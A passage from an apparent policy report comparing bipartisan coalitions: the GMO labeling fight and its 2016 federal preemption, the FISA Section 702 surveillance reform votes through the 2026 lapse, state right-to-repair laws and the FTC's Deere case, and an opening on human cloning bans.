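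Until Vermont passed its labeling law, the companies had won whenever Congress did nothing. Now the law would require labels from July 1 unless Congress overrode it. The companies needed 60 senators to pass a bill, and the labeling campaign needed only 41 to block it. The companies' allies would have to offer something to get the remaining votes.

Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, negotiated a bill that required companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients nationwide and overrode state labeling laws. The Senate passed it on July 7 by 63 to 30, and the House passed it a week later by 306 to 117. The yes votes outnumbered the Republicans in each chamber, so at least nine in the Senate and 59 in the House came from the Democratic side. Bernie Sanders, whose state's law the bill would override, voted no. Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks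 after Vermont's Act 120 took effect.

### What the federal law required

| | Vermont's Act 120 | Federal law of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Foods covered | Made entirely or partly with genetic engineering | Containing modified genetic material |
| Form of disclosure | Words on the label | Words, a symbol or a digital link |
| Fines | Up to $1,000 a day per product | None |
| Start | July 1, 2016 | After the Department of Agriculture wrote a rule |

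The definition in *Public Law 114–216* (2016) covers food only if it contains genetic material that was altered in a laboratory in a way that conventional breeding or nature could not have produced. Nearly all American sugar beets are genetically modified, but refining removes almost all the DNA from the sugar. Vermont's law was based on how the food was made, so a candy bar sweetened with this sugar would normally have needed a label. It was unclear whether the federal law required one. National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* (2016) raised the same question about soy oil and corn syrup before Obama signed the bill. The Agriculture Department's rule, published in December 2018, exempted refined ingredients if tests could not detect modified DNA in them.

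Each manufacturer could choose how to disclose. If it chose a digital link, the package had to carry the words "Scan here for more food information", which didn't mention genetic engineering. To compare six cereals labeled this way, a shopper would have to scan six boxes and read six web pages. In the Mellman poll, 88 percent of voters had preferred a label printed on the package. But the law also required the department to study whether shoppers could use the links, and to provide another option if they couldn't.

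Knowingly failing to disclose was illegal, but the law set no fine and barred the department from recalling unlabeled food. The department could audit a company's records and publish a summary of the results. The summary might embarrass a well-known brand but would probably matter less to a company few shoppers had heard of.

The law immediately barred states from requiring labels on genetically engineered food or seed unless their rules were identical to the federal standard. Vermont stopped enforcing Act 120 within days. Its attorney general, William Sorrell, said the state's law had forced the federal government to act, but that corporate interests had managed to "water down" the federal standard (Gerrard 2016, *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law*). The federal requirement did not become compulsory until January 2022, so for more than five years no American law in force required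 companies to label these foods.

### Why the organic industry and consumer groups split

The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic food companies, supported the compromise. The bill would require disclosure in 50 states instead of one, and it covered some products containing meat that Vermont had exempted. Two other clauses benefited organic companies. They could advertise certified organic food as "non-GMO" without further proof, and a competitor could not make the same claim merely because its food was exempt from disclosure. A maker of ordinary beet sugar, for example, could avoid the label but could not use the exemption to call its sugar "non-GMO". As Yandle's theory would predict, the economic partner accepted a version of the rule that protected its market.

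Consumers Union and the Center for Food Safety opposed the bill because its definition was too narrow, it set no penalties, and it let companies use digital links instead of printed labels. They wanted a label that anyone could read in the store, and shoppers without a smartphone or a signal couldn't use the links.

Some companies sided with the consumer groups, so profit doesn't explain the whole split. Dr. Bronner's, a soap company that had given $1.75 million to the Washington campaign, left the trade association in protest. An association of organic seed growers also left for the same reason.

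The best argument for the compromise is that Vermont could still have lost in court. The companies had appealed, and a ruling that mandatory labels violated free speech would have threatened similar laws in every state. But the trial judge had thought the label requirement fairly safe, and large companies were already complying with it. Supporters of labeling in the Senate could have waited a few months to see how many more would comply. Instead, they gave up a working law for one whose most important details the Agriculture Department had yet to write.

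Federal preemption can end a coalition without either party turning against its cause. An industry that is losing in the states accepts the campaign's principle in exchange for a weaker national rule that overrides state laws, and legislators can truthfully say they voted for what the public wanted. The alliance then splits over whether to accept the rule, and members who reject it can no longer seek stronger laws in the states. The technology industry's allies have also tried to preempt state AI laws, at first without offering a national standard in return.

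### Labels, lawsuits and a new food movement

The labels seem to have had very little effect on what people bought, though both sides had expected them to change it. Aaron Adalja and other economists examined grocery sales and found no measurable additional effect from the mandatory labels. Shoppers who cared had already been buying products with voluntary "non-GMO" labels, and the publicity around the state campaigns had encouraged more of them to do so. Attitudes did change in Vermont. Lusk and the economist Jane Kolodinsky found that opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19 percent there after Act 120, relative to the rest of the country, perhaps because a plain label made the technology seem less sinister.

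If that's right, the companies spent a great deal to prevent a small loss. According to Craig, they and biotechnology firms spent about $100 million fighting state labeling laws in 2015 alone. The labeling campaign may have influenced shoppers more through its publicity than it could have through the label.

The consumer groups kept fighting in court and won back some of what they had lost. The Agriculture Department's own study had found that many shoppers would struggle with digital links. The department responded by letting companies offer the information by text message, but in September 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that this was not an adequate remedy. In October 2025 an appeals court also rejected the exemption for refined foods, because a food can contain modified genetic material even if a test fails to detect it. The appeals court let the department keep the word "bioengineered",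 which the groups had called unfamiliar and confusing. These rulings could bring the federal standard closer to Vermont's, but courts can't add fines to the federal law.

The demand for GMO labeling could have found new supporters on the right in Make America Healthy Again, the movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became Trump's health secretary in 2025. Kennedy, a former Democrat, had helped sue Monsanto over its weed killer, and many of his followers distrust the companies that paid to defeat the state ballot measures. But the movement's main food campaigns in 2025 were against artificial dyes, additives and heavily processed food. That June, Republican-governed Texas enacted a law requiring warnings on foods that contain any of 44 additives. The 2016 law barred it from requiring a similar label for genetically modified ingredients.

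## A coalition that lasted but seldom won: surveillance reform

The federal labeling law has no expiry date, so the campaign that lost in 2016 can't count on another vote. Critics of government surveillance have had a vote every few years, because Congress usually sets an expiry date for its most disputed surveillance powers. Liberals and libertarian-leaning conservatives voted together to limit those powers under Obama, Trump and Biden. They have never won the rule they want most, but the main law they had been trying to change expired in June 2026.

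### Section 702 and the demand for a warrant

That law is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' calls, emails and messages from American companies, as long as the foreigners are outside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, approves the agencies' general procedures for up to a year at a time rather than issuing an order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

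Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) targets an engineer in Istanbul whom it suspects of selling missile parts, and a student in Ohio emails the engineer about renting an apartment. The NSA is not allowed to target the student, but it now has those emails. An FBI agent who later takes an interest in her can search the collected messages for her name. To get the same emails from her email provider, the agent would normally need a warrant, which requires persuading a judge that there is probable cause to suspect a crime. Reformers want a similar requirement for searching the messages the NSA has collected.

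Intelligence officials object that the government already holds the messages lawfully. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a second permission would be a mistake in matters as serious as terrorism, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). An agent may also want to search for a foreign hacker's victim, who is not suspected of anything. The reformers' 2024 proposal addressed some of these cases with exceptions for imminent threats to life, searches with the person's consent and known signatures of cyberattacks, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series II* (2024).

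Both the left and the right can point to abuses. A court found that FBI officials had repeatedly broken their own rules when searching for information about the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol (AP, 2026).

### House votes under three presidents

The coalition first showed its strength over a different program. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The next month Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican from Michigan, proposed an amendment to stop the agency from collecting the records of people who were not under investigation. The amendment lost by 12 votes. The Obama White House had lobbied against it, and so had Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, according to The Nation's *Historic Bipartisan Vote Narrowly Fails to Derail NSA Spying*.

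| House vote | President | Democrats for limits | Republicans for limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013, on phone records | Obama | 111 of 194 | 94 of 228 | Lost 205–217 |
| June 2014, on searches for Americans | Obama | 158 of 187 | 135 of 229 | Passed 293–123 |
| January 2018, on a warrant requirement and other limits | Trump | 125 of 180 | 58 of 236 | Lost 183–233 |
| April 2024, on a warrant requirement | Biden | 84 of 210 | 128 of 214 | Lost 212–212 |

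The 2014 amendment would have denied money for warrantless searches of Section 702 data, but congressional negotiators left it out of the final spending law. The House passed a similar amendment in 2015, and negotiators left that out too.

The coalition's clearest success came in 2015. The legal authority for the phone records program was due to expire on June 1, and a federal appeals court had just ruled that it didn't permit bulk collection. Senate Republican leaders wanted to renew it unchanged, but Rand Paul blocked even short extensions, and the authority lapsed. The next day the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 to 32. The House had already approved it by 338 to 88, with large majorities of both parties. The law left the records with the phone companies and required the government to seek court approval for specific ones. Obama supported it by then, while Paul, Amash and Bernie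 Sanders voted no because they thought it too weak.

In January 2018, after the House rejected Amash's broader alternative, Congress renewed Section 702 for six years. The Senate motion to end debate got exactly the 60 votes it needed.

The next renewal was closer. In April 2024 Donald Trump, who was running for president, told Congress to "KILL FISA", and 19 House Republicans stopped a five-year renewal from reaching the floor. House leaders shortened it to two years to win them back. The warrant amendment, by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, then failed on a tie. Speaker Mike Johnson voted against it. Switching his vote would have passed it, and colleagues were angry that he didn't, according to the Washington Examiner's *Johnson catches heat for 'tiebreaker' vote on FISA warrants* (2024). The House passed the renewal without a warrant requirement, 273 to 147.

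### The failed extensions of April 2026

When the two years ran out, Trump was president again and wanted an 18-month extension with no changes. In the early hours of April 17, 2026, House leaders tried a five-year extension with some new limits. It failed 200 to 220, with 12 Republicans voting against it. They then tried to bring up Trump's version and lost 197 to 228, with 20 Republicans against and four Democrats in favor. After 2 a.m. the House settled for an extension to April 30.

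The five-year text included what its drafters called a warrant requirement, but Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that it only restated the FBI's existing power to seek a warrant when it had probable cause. Thomas Massie called it "just a placebo". But the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026) reports that some Republicans opposed the text because they wanted no new limits. So, as in the weapons example, some of the text's opponents wanted opposite changes.

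On April 29 the House passed a three-year extension of Section 702 by 235 to 191. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026), 42 Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans against. The bill would have required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval and write a justification for each search, and made intentional misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. It would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar to consumers, a ban many conservatives had demanded. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had already said the ban was "not happening", according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026).

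The Senate sent back a 45-day extension instead, and the House passed it on April 30 by 261 to 111. In return, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and longtime critic of the program, had secured a promise that a secret court opinion would be released within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Senate Intelligence Committee leaders asked the administration to release the opinion, but it was still secret in early December.

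### Bill Pulte and the June deadline

By early June, senators were close to agreeing on a three-year extension with moderate limits and no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was known for using his office to attack the president's opponents, and Democrats feared he would search intelligence databases for damaging information about them. "Pulte's gotta go before anything else should happen," said Chuck Schumer, now the Senate minority leader, as Deseret News (2026) reported.

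On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up an extension. Seven Republicans voted no, as did every voting Democrat except John Fetterman of Pennsylvania. On June 11 the House rejected an extension to July 2 by 218 to 198, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority to pass it. The law expired at the end of the next day, for the first time since its passage.

The two House votes on short extensions help separate the coalition's part from the dispute over Pulte. Neither bill would have changed the searches.

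| Short extension | Republicans against | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | 26 | 85 |
| June 11 | 19 | 199 |

These figures come from reports by the legislative news service Legis1 on the April and June votes. Republican opposition fell slightly while Democratic opposition more than doubled. Pulte's appointment was the obvious new reason to vote no, though some Democrats may also have been tired of stopgaps, and more members voted in June. Even if all 19 Republican opponents had switched, the June bill would have been 61 votes short.

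The coalition mattered more in creating the deadline. If Trump's April version had passed, Section 702 would have run until October 2027 and Democrats would have had nothing to withhold over Pulte. Most of the Democrats who voted to block it may not have been reformers, since the minority party usually opposes the majority's procedural motions. In the Senate, with seven Republicans holding out, Thune needed at least 14 Democrats to reach 60 votes and got one.

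Democratic leaders gave both reasons for their opposition in a joint statement, quoted in Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline*, that rejected renewal "without significant reforms" and attacked Pulte. Some of them evidently cared more about Pulte. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, signed the statement but was asking for a quick renewal by November, after the Senate had confirmed the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton as director. Schumer and Elizabeth Warren said in July that they would still oppose renewal under Clayton (Silverio, 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*).

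### Why the collection goes on

The surveillance continued after the law expired. Under the 2008 law, any order already in force continues until its own expiry date, and the surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March 2026. The Brennan Center, which favors a warrant requirement, calculates that the approval runs until March 17, 2027.

Companies must still hand over messages and are still legally protected when they do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A company could challenge an order in court, but the surveillance court ruled in 2008 that it could enforce orders issued under an earlier law that had since expired. Companies that refuse risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

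After the approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly get such orders for 350,000 people. The chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees have asked the administration to prepare an executive order in case one is needed to fill the gap. Such an order might keep some surveillance going, but it would face legal doubts that a new statute would avoid.

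### The fight over the defense bill

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, which gave supporters of the old law a reason to act before January. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Himes, who is in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, warned that "a very different 702" would emerge from the next Congress (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also wanted a renewal before the end of the year.

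Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On November 12 more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill. Negotiators had still not settled whether to include it by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). There is a precedent for including it, since the defense bill of December 2023 extended Section 702 for four months. Doing so again would deny the reformers a separate vote on a warrant requirement.

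### Does the coalition only oppose the other party's president?

Many voters do seem to judge surveillance by who is president.

| Pollster | Presidents compared | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Bush (2006) and Obama (2013) | 75%, then 52% | 37%, then 64% |
| Gallup | Bush (2006) and Obama (2013) | 49%, then 32% | 16%, then 49% |
| YouGov | Obama (2014) and Trump (2017) | 25%, then 42% | 30%, then 16% |

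The figures come from Talking Points Memo's *Pew Poll*, Gallup, and YouGov's *Compared to the Obama era, 50% fewer Republicans now think the government*. Pew's 2006 question was about listening to calls and reading emails without court approval, while its 2013 question was about tracking phone records under secret court orders. The second program sounds less intrusive, which may explain some of the Democrats' increase but makes the Republicans' decline more striking.

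Most individual voters may still hold steady opinions. *Political Regimes and Institutional Support* found that large majorities of people interviewed both before and after Trump first took office did not change their views about executive power. *Partisan context and procedural values*, using a similar method, found that views on presidential secrecy did flip by party after the 2016 election. These findings are compatible because a minority of voters can shift a party's overall opinion. The rise among Republicans in the YouGov polls, for example, could have come from as few as 17 in every 100 changing sides.

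A Democrat who trusted Obama with a database of phone calls but doesn't trust Trump with it isn't necessarily a hypocrite. As Washington Monthly argued, it is hard to judge a powerful tool without considering who will use it. Even so, a surveillance reform coalition loses this voter's support when a Democrat becomes president.

Members of Congress also shift, depending on which party holds the White House. Republican support for limits was about 25 percent in the 2018 vote, under Trump, and 60 percent in 2024, under Biden. Democratic support fell from 69 percent to 40. The amendments differed and so did many of the members, but the pattern is clear. Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that it was "important to get the warrant requirement" (*Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants*, 2025). By April he was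 helping Trump seek a renewal without one.

Other votes don't fit this explanation. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 57 percent of Democratic voters approved of the government's data collection in July 2013. That same month, 57 percent of House Democrats who voted chose to restrict it, against the wishes of a Democratic president and their own leaders. In 2026 Massie, Rand Paul and about 20 other Republicans held out against Trump, while Himes and Warner supported surveillance powers for a president they distrusted.

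The coalition has a core of roughly a quarter of House Republicans and two fifths of House Democrats, or about 140 members of a full House. This estimate uses the lowest share of each party voting for reform in the four House votes. Other members tend to join or leave when the presidency changes parties. Because one party's members tend to join as the other's leave, the coalition got 205 votes under Obama, 183 under Trump and 212 under Biden on its three hardest tests. It never came close to disappearing, but a change of president wasn't enough to give it a majority.

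### Why the coalition has lasted

Sunset dates solve the problem that stopped the Big Tech bills, because leaders who want to keep an expiring law have to bring it to the floor. The deadline gives reformers a date to organize around and advocacy groups a reason to maintain their alliance between votes. Reformers can also bargain for another deadline. The Republicans who won a two-year renewal in 2024 did not get a warrant requirement, but the short term made the 2026 fight possible.

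The coalition can use those deadlines because it needs few Republican votes to block a renewal. With a Republican majority of only a few seats, 20 Republicans could stop Trump's extension if Democrats also voted no. The same advantage helped the left-right alliance that blocked a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

A deadline is more useful here because the two wings want nearly the same text. Both justify it by the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. Tom McClintock, a conservative from California, relied on this principle to explain his vote for the 2013 amendment, and he admitted that catching terrorists would be easier without it (*Vote Note on AMASH AMENDMENT TO HR 2397*, 2013). A liberal civil rights lawyer could have agreed with most of his statement. Someone who has already accepted that drawback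 has less reason to change sides when a president from their own party says the program is useful.

Surveillance reform has both the deadlines and the principle, so it's hard to tell which matters more. The campaign to audit the Federal Reserve had a specific shared demand but no recurring deadline, and it lost most of its support on the left in Congress within a few years. That suggests the deadlines matter more, but the left also had a new reason to defend the Fed at the time.

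### Why it seldom wins

The main opponents of a warrant requirement are the people in Congress who know most about the program, the members of the intelligence committees. They see secret reports that their colleagues mostly don't. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Many other members of Congress defer to the committees. Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat, told NOTUS that he voted for the April 29 bill because he trusted Himes and other Democrats on the Intelligence Committee, though he called its reforms "modest".

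Those members may be right about the danger. But they also work closely with the agencies they oversee, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Party leaders have another reason for caution, because voters could blame them for an attack that a search might have prevented, while few would notice a search that violated someone's privacy. Pelosi opposed limits under Obama and Johnson opposed them under Biden, so leaders have opposed limits whether or not their own party held the White House.

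Leaders also control which reforms get a vote, so a deadline can force a vote on renewal without forcing one on a warrant requirement. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, the privacy group EPIC (2026) blamed the June impasse on Republican leaders' refusal to allow floor votes on serious reforms, including several Senate bills.

Leaders can instead offer smaller reforms that satisfy wavering members. The 2024 renewal contained 56 changes, but most of the decline in the FBI's searches for Americans' data came before it. The FBI made nearly three million searches in 2021, according to testimony described by Legis1 (2026), and reported 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Supporters of the program cite the drop since 2022 as proof that the reforms worked, but the FBI's own earlier changes, made under pressure from the court and Congress, probably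 explain more of the overall decline. Democrats also doubted the latest numbers because the Trump administration had dismantled much of the oversight meant to verify them.

The expiry gives the reformers a better bargaining position than they had at any earlier renewal. Until 2026, they had to add a warrant requirement to a law that most members wanted to keep. If Congress passes nothing before March 17, 2027, the program loses its legal basis, so Trump would risk the program by vetoing a bill with a warrant requirement. Food companies faced a similar choice when Vermont's labeling law took effect, and they accepted a federal requirement they had long opposed. A renewal in the defense bill would remove that pressure.

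## A coalition that lasted and won: right to repair

Only Congress can rewrite a federal surveillance law, so surveillance reformers have to win there. The right-to-repair campaign has struggled in Congress too, but it could also try fifty state legislatures, and by July 2026 it had won laws in 13 states. These laws make manufacturers give owners and independent shops what they need to fix phones, cars, wheelchairs or tractors. Progressive consumer groups support them because repairs save money and reduce waste, and many conservatives do because they think people should be free to fix what they own.

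### How manufacturers restrict repair

When a sensor fails on a John Deere combine during harvest, the machine's computer records a fault code and may shut down the engine. The farmer can buy and install a new sensor, but it won't work until special software pairs it with the combine. According to the FTC, Deere had the only software that could do every electronic repair on its machines, and gave it only to authorized dealers. The farmer had to wait for a dealer's technician while the crop stood in the field.

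Makers of phones and laptops also withhold manuals, parts and diagnostic tools, and some use software to lock a part to one device, a practice called pairing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the laws protecting that software can make an unauthorized repair a crime.

Most repair laws require manufacturers to offer owners and independent shops the parts, tools and manuals they give their authorized repairers, on "fair and reasonable terms". Maryland's wheelchair law defines that phrase unusually strictly. Parts can't cost more than the suggested retail price, manuals must be practically free, and software must be free and work without the manufacturer's permission. Oregon and Washington also restrict parts pairing. In Washington, manufacturers can't use it to block a working replacement part, make the device work less well, or show misleading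 warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss.

### From cars to phones and tractors

Massachusetts voters approved a car repair law in 2012 with more than 80 percent of the vote. Two years later, trade associations for carmakers and repair businesses agreed to apply similar terms nationwide. One state had changed how a national industry behaved, as Vermont later did with food labels. In 2020, Massachusetts voters extended the law to data that cars transmit wirelessly, and carmakers sued. A federal judge dismissed their remaining claims in February 2025, but the carmakers appealed.

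Colorado passed a right-to-repair law for powered wheelchairs in 2022, one for farm equipment in 2023 and one for most electronics in 2024. New York, Minnesota, California and Oregon also passed right-to-repair laws for electronics between 2022 and 2024.

In 2025, Texas became the first Republican-led state to pass a repair law. The vote was 126 to 0 in the House and 31 to 0 in the Senate. iFixit, which campaigns for these laws, reported in *Texas Is Fixin’ to Fix Repair* that the consumer group TexPIRG and the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation both backed the bill, and concluded that repair isn't a partisan issue.

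The pattern across the states is more partisan than that. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) counts 13 states with a law covering at least one kind of product. Nine cover electronics, four wheelchairs, two cars and one farm equipment, with Colorado and Washington covering more than one. (The Repair Association's *Learn About the Right to Repair* lists only ten states, leaving out Maine, Maryland and Massachusetts.)

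| Control of the state government in 2026 | States | States with a repair law |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats hold the governorship and legislature | 16 | 9 |
| Republicans hold both | 23 | 1 (Texas) |
| Divided | 11 | 3 (Kansas, Minnesota, Nevada) |

Kansas has a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor, and Minnesota passed its law when Democrats controlled the whole state government. Republicans' general reluctance to regulate business may explain much of the difference. But the difference doesn't look like the division over net neutrality, since no Republican in the Texas legislature voted against the bill.

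### The Deere case under two presidents

In July 2021 President Joe Biden directed the FTC to write rules protecting repair, but the agency never proposed any. On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the FTC sued Deere for monopolizing repairs of its large tractors and combines. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner whom Donald Trump made chairman days later, opposed filing the case.

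Ferguson could have tried to drop the lawsuit, but the commission pursued it. In June 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026). Deere settled on July 8, 2026, with the FTC and five states, all with Democratic attorneys general.

For ten years, Deere must give farmers and independent shops the same repair resources it gives dealers, including those needed to clear fault codes, pair new parts and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must also share any future repair tool that more than half of its American dealers have. The five states will supervise compliance alongside the FTC, so the settlement depends less on one president's appointees than the TikTok law did. The settlement still needed the judge's approval when Deere signed it.

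The settlement is decent evidence that the cause survived a change of president, but farmers' own lawyers had already won major concessions from Deere. In April 2026 Deere agreed to settle a separate class action by paying $99 million and opening its repair tools for ten years. The judge then questioned whether the FTC still had a case. Before legal fees, the money comes to less than $500 for each of the more than 200,000 farmers, so access to the tools probably matters more.

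Trump revoked Biden's order in August 2025, but in June 2026 he signed a memorandum on the "freedom to fix", in which he told the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify which repairs to emissions systems are legal. His support for repair is narrower than Biden's and mostly concerns vehicles and farm equipment.

### Two defeats in Congress

A proposal by Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, would have required contractors to supply manuals, technical data and parts lists so that the armed forces could repair their own equipment. One manufacturer had told troops in a combat zone to replace a malfunctioning CT scanner, according to The Intercept's *Congress Quietly Kills Military “Right to Repair”* (2025).

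The House and Senate each passed a version of the proposal in 2025, and the White House publicly supported it, as Fox News reported. That December, congressional leaders removed it while negotiating the final defense bill. Contractors had argued that companies wouldn't sell to the Pentagon if they had to give up trade secrets. Deere, Garmin and Philips were among the companies that lobbied on the bill, and some of the companies' lobbying reports mentioned repair, according to coverage that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) republished. The negotiations were secret, so nobody outside them can say for certain who removed the provision.

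Both chambers' drafts of the next defense bill again include a right-to-repair provision. The House passed its bill in July 2026 by 216 to 212. The Senate failed to take up its own, so it might negotiate from its committee's draft, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) reported that in late October the military and its contractors were still at odds over repair.

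The REPAIR Act, a bill about cars, has advanced in a weaker form. The original would give owners and independent shops access to a vehicle's data, including data it sends wirelessly. On May 21, 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 1 for a larger vehicle bill that includes the weaker version. That version would turn two voluntary agreements into federal law and let the FTC enforce them, but it leaves out wireless data, according to CBT News' *House committee advances amended REPAIR Act*.

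The Auto Care Association (2026), which represents parts makers and independent shops, said the bill "falls short" but welcomed the FTC's new powers. The National Automobile Dealers Association, whose members compete with those shops, asked Congress to keep the weaker text. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, wanted a floor vote on the original bill and said "the votes are there", according to the Office of Representative Davidson. By late August, the House was considering adding the weaker text to a transportation bill after the election, and the Senate sponsor had offered his version in committee and withdrawn it (NADA (2026)).

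Faegre Drinker expects the federal rules to add to state laws. If that's right, the bill would not repeat the preemption that ended the GMO labeling campaign in the states.

### Do the state laws work?

Critics within the movement think many of its victories are hollow. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) reported in August that no state had visibly enforced any of the newer laws, though some were several years old. It also criticized loopholes, including those added to New York's law after the legislature passed it.

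The penalties for breaking the electronics laws vary enormously, as Faegre Drinker's survey shows.

| State | Who can enforce the law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general and local prosecutors | $1,000 to $5,000 a day |
| Colorado | Private plaintiffs | Damages but no fines |
| Kansas | Attorney general | No fines, only court orders |
| Minnesota | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
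| New York | Attorney general and, in limited cases, authorized repairers | $500 per violation |
| Oregon | Attorney general | $1,000 a day from July 2027 |

The exemptions can matter more than the fines. Texas's law exempts cars, farm equipment, medical devices and game consoles, and covers only products with a wholesale price of at least $50. The state's attorney general must give a company 30 days to correct a violation before taking action. Texas and Kansas also let a manufacturer refund or replace a product instead of supplying what's needed to fix it. That may satisfy the owner, but the repair shop gets no work and the old device may still end up in a landfill.

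Colorado relies on private plaintiffs to enforce its law, which led to what seem to be the first lawsuits under it. In August 2026 Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, sued the payment company Toast and two camera makers for withholding parts, manuals and software, according to Bode. The courts had yet to decide whether the companies had broken the law.

Some companies may be complying with these laws, so a shortage of lawsuits doesn't prove that companies are ignoring them. *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), by the Tech Care Association, a trade group for repair businesses, reports that Apple and Google have posted repair resources. That is a real change, but a manual doesn't help much if the part costs nearly as much as a new phone.

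Cars provide the longest test, since the nationwide agreement dates from 2014. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026), in *Closing Shop*, surveyed independent shops and found that 88 percent of mechanics had turned away at least one repair in the past year because they lacked software. About one repair in five at these shops needed the manufacturer's software, and mechanics spent an estimated 1.25 hours on each of those repairs buying the software, downloading it, logging in and waiting. All three researchers work for groups that campaign for repair laws, but the delays suggest how carmakers can provide access while making it slow and expensive to use, and the phrase "fair and reasonable terms" leaves room for dispute over whether they may do so.

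### Why the coalition has lasted

Right to repair has faced much less party conflict than surveillance reform or net neutrality. Biden's 2021 order could have made it a Democratic cause, but no Republican leader seems to have told supporters to oppose it. In 2025 the Texas legislature passed its right-to-repair law without a single No vote. Conservatives were still making the case in October 2026, when *Manufacturers are rigging the repair market* (McGuire, 2026) accused manufacturers of squeezing out independent shops. The coalition has lasted, but nobody knows how it would do if a president attacked it.

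Its members also have financial reasons to stay. A farmer can lose part of a crop while waiting for a technician, and an independent shop can lose its business, so the coalition includes the kind of economically motivated partner Yandle described. *FTC reaches settlement with Deere in ‘right to repair’ suit* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the Montana Farmers Union pushed for a repair law in each of the state's last three legislative sessions. Montana still has no such law. In Iowa, a farm equipment repair bill advanced in April 2026, but the state was not among the 13 in July.

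Farmers are probably the movement's most sympathetic members, but only Colorado has a right-to-repair law for farm equipment. California, Minnesota, Texas and Washington left farm machinery out of their electronics laws. Beneficiaries like farmers help explain why the campaign continues after defeats, but they don't explain its victories.

The campaign has won partly because legislators can divide its demand by product. Exempting an industry gives it less reason to fight, and the remaining bill still helps some people. A superintelligence ban would be harder to divide. A divisible demand also has a disadvantage, because manufacturers can settle with one group at a time. In 2023 four farm-equipment makers promised to share repair materials, and the organizations that signed the agreements promised not to support laws that went further.

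Being able to try in many states may matter even more. Legislators had introduced repair bills in all 50 by early 2025, according to Techdirt's *All 50 States Have Now Pushed ‘Right To Repair’ Laws* (2025), and more than 50 bills followed in 22 states in 2026. The campaign has failed in 37 states so far, but a defeat in Montana doesn't affect farmers' repair rights in Colorado.

The military proposal had sympathetic beneficiaries, support from both parties and the president's backing, but it had to go through Congress, where a few negotiators removed it. That makes the state explanation more convincing, although defense contractors may also have more influence in Congress than phone makers have in most statehouses.

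Low public attention may also have helped, by giving party leaders little reason to take sides. But there is no good measure of how closely voters follow the issue, and low attention also helps opponents of right to repair. The negotiators who dropped the military provision probably didn't expect many voters to notice.

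## Agreement on a ban but not on its scope: human cloning

Opponents of human cloning found it much harder to settle for part of what they wanted than right-to-repair campaigners did, who could leave tractors out of a bill and still pass the rest. In the early 2000s nearly everyone in Congress wanted to outlaw the birth of a cloned baby. The House passed a ban twice, but no federal ban became law.

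Human cloning is the closest precedent in this report for prohibiting a technology before anyone uses it. The House first voted on a ban in July 2001, almost four months before the first announcement of a cloned human embryo.

### One technique with two uses

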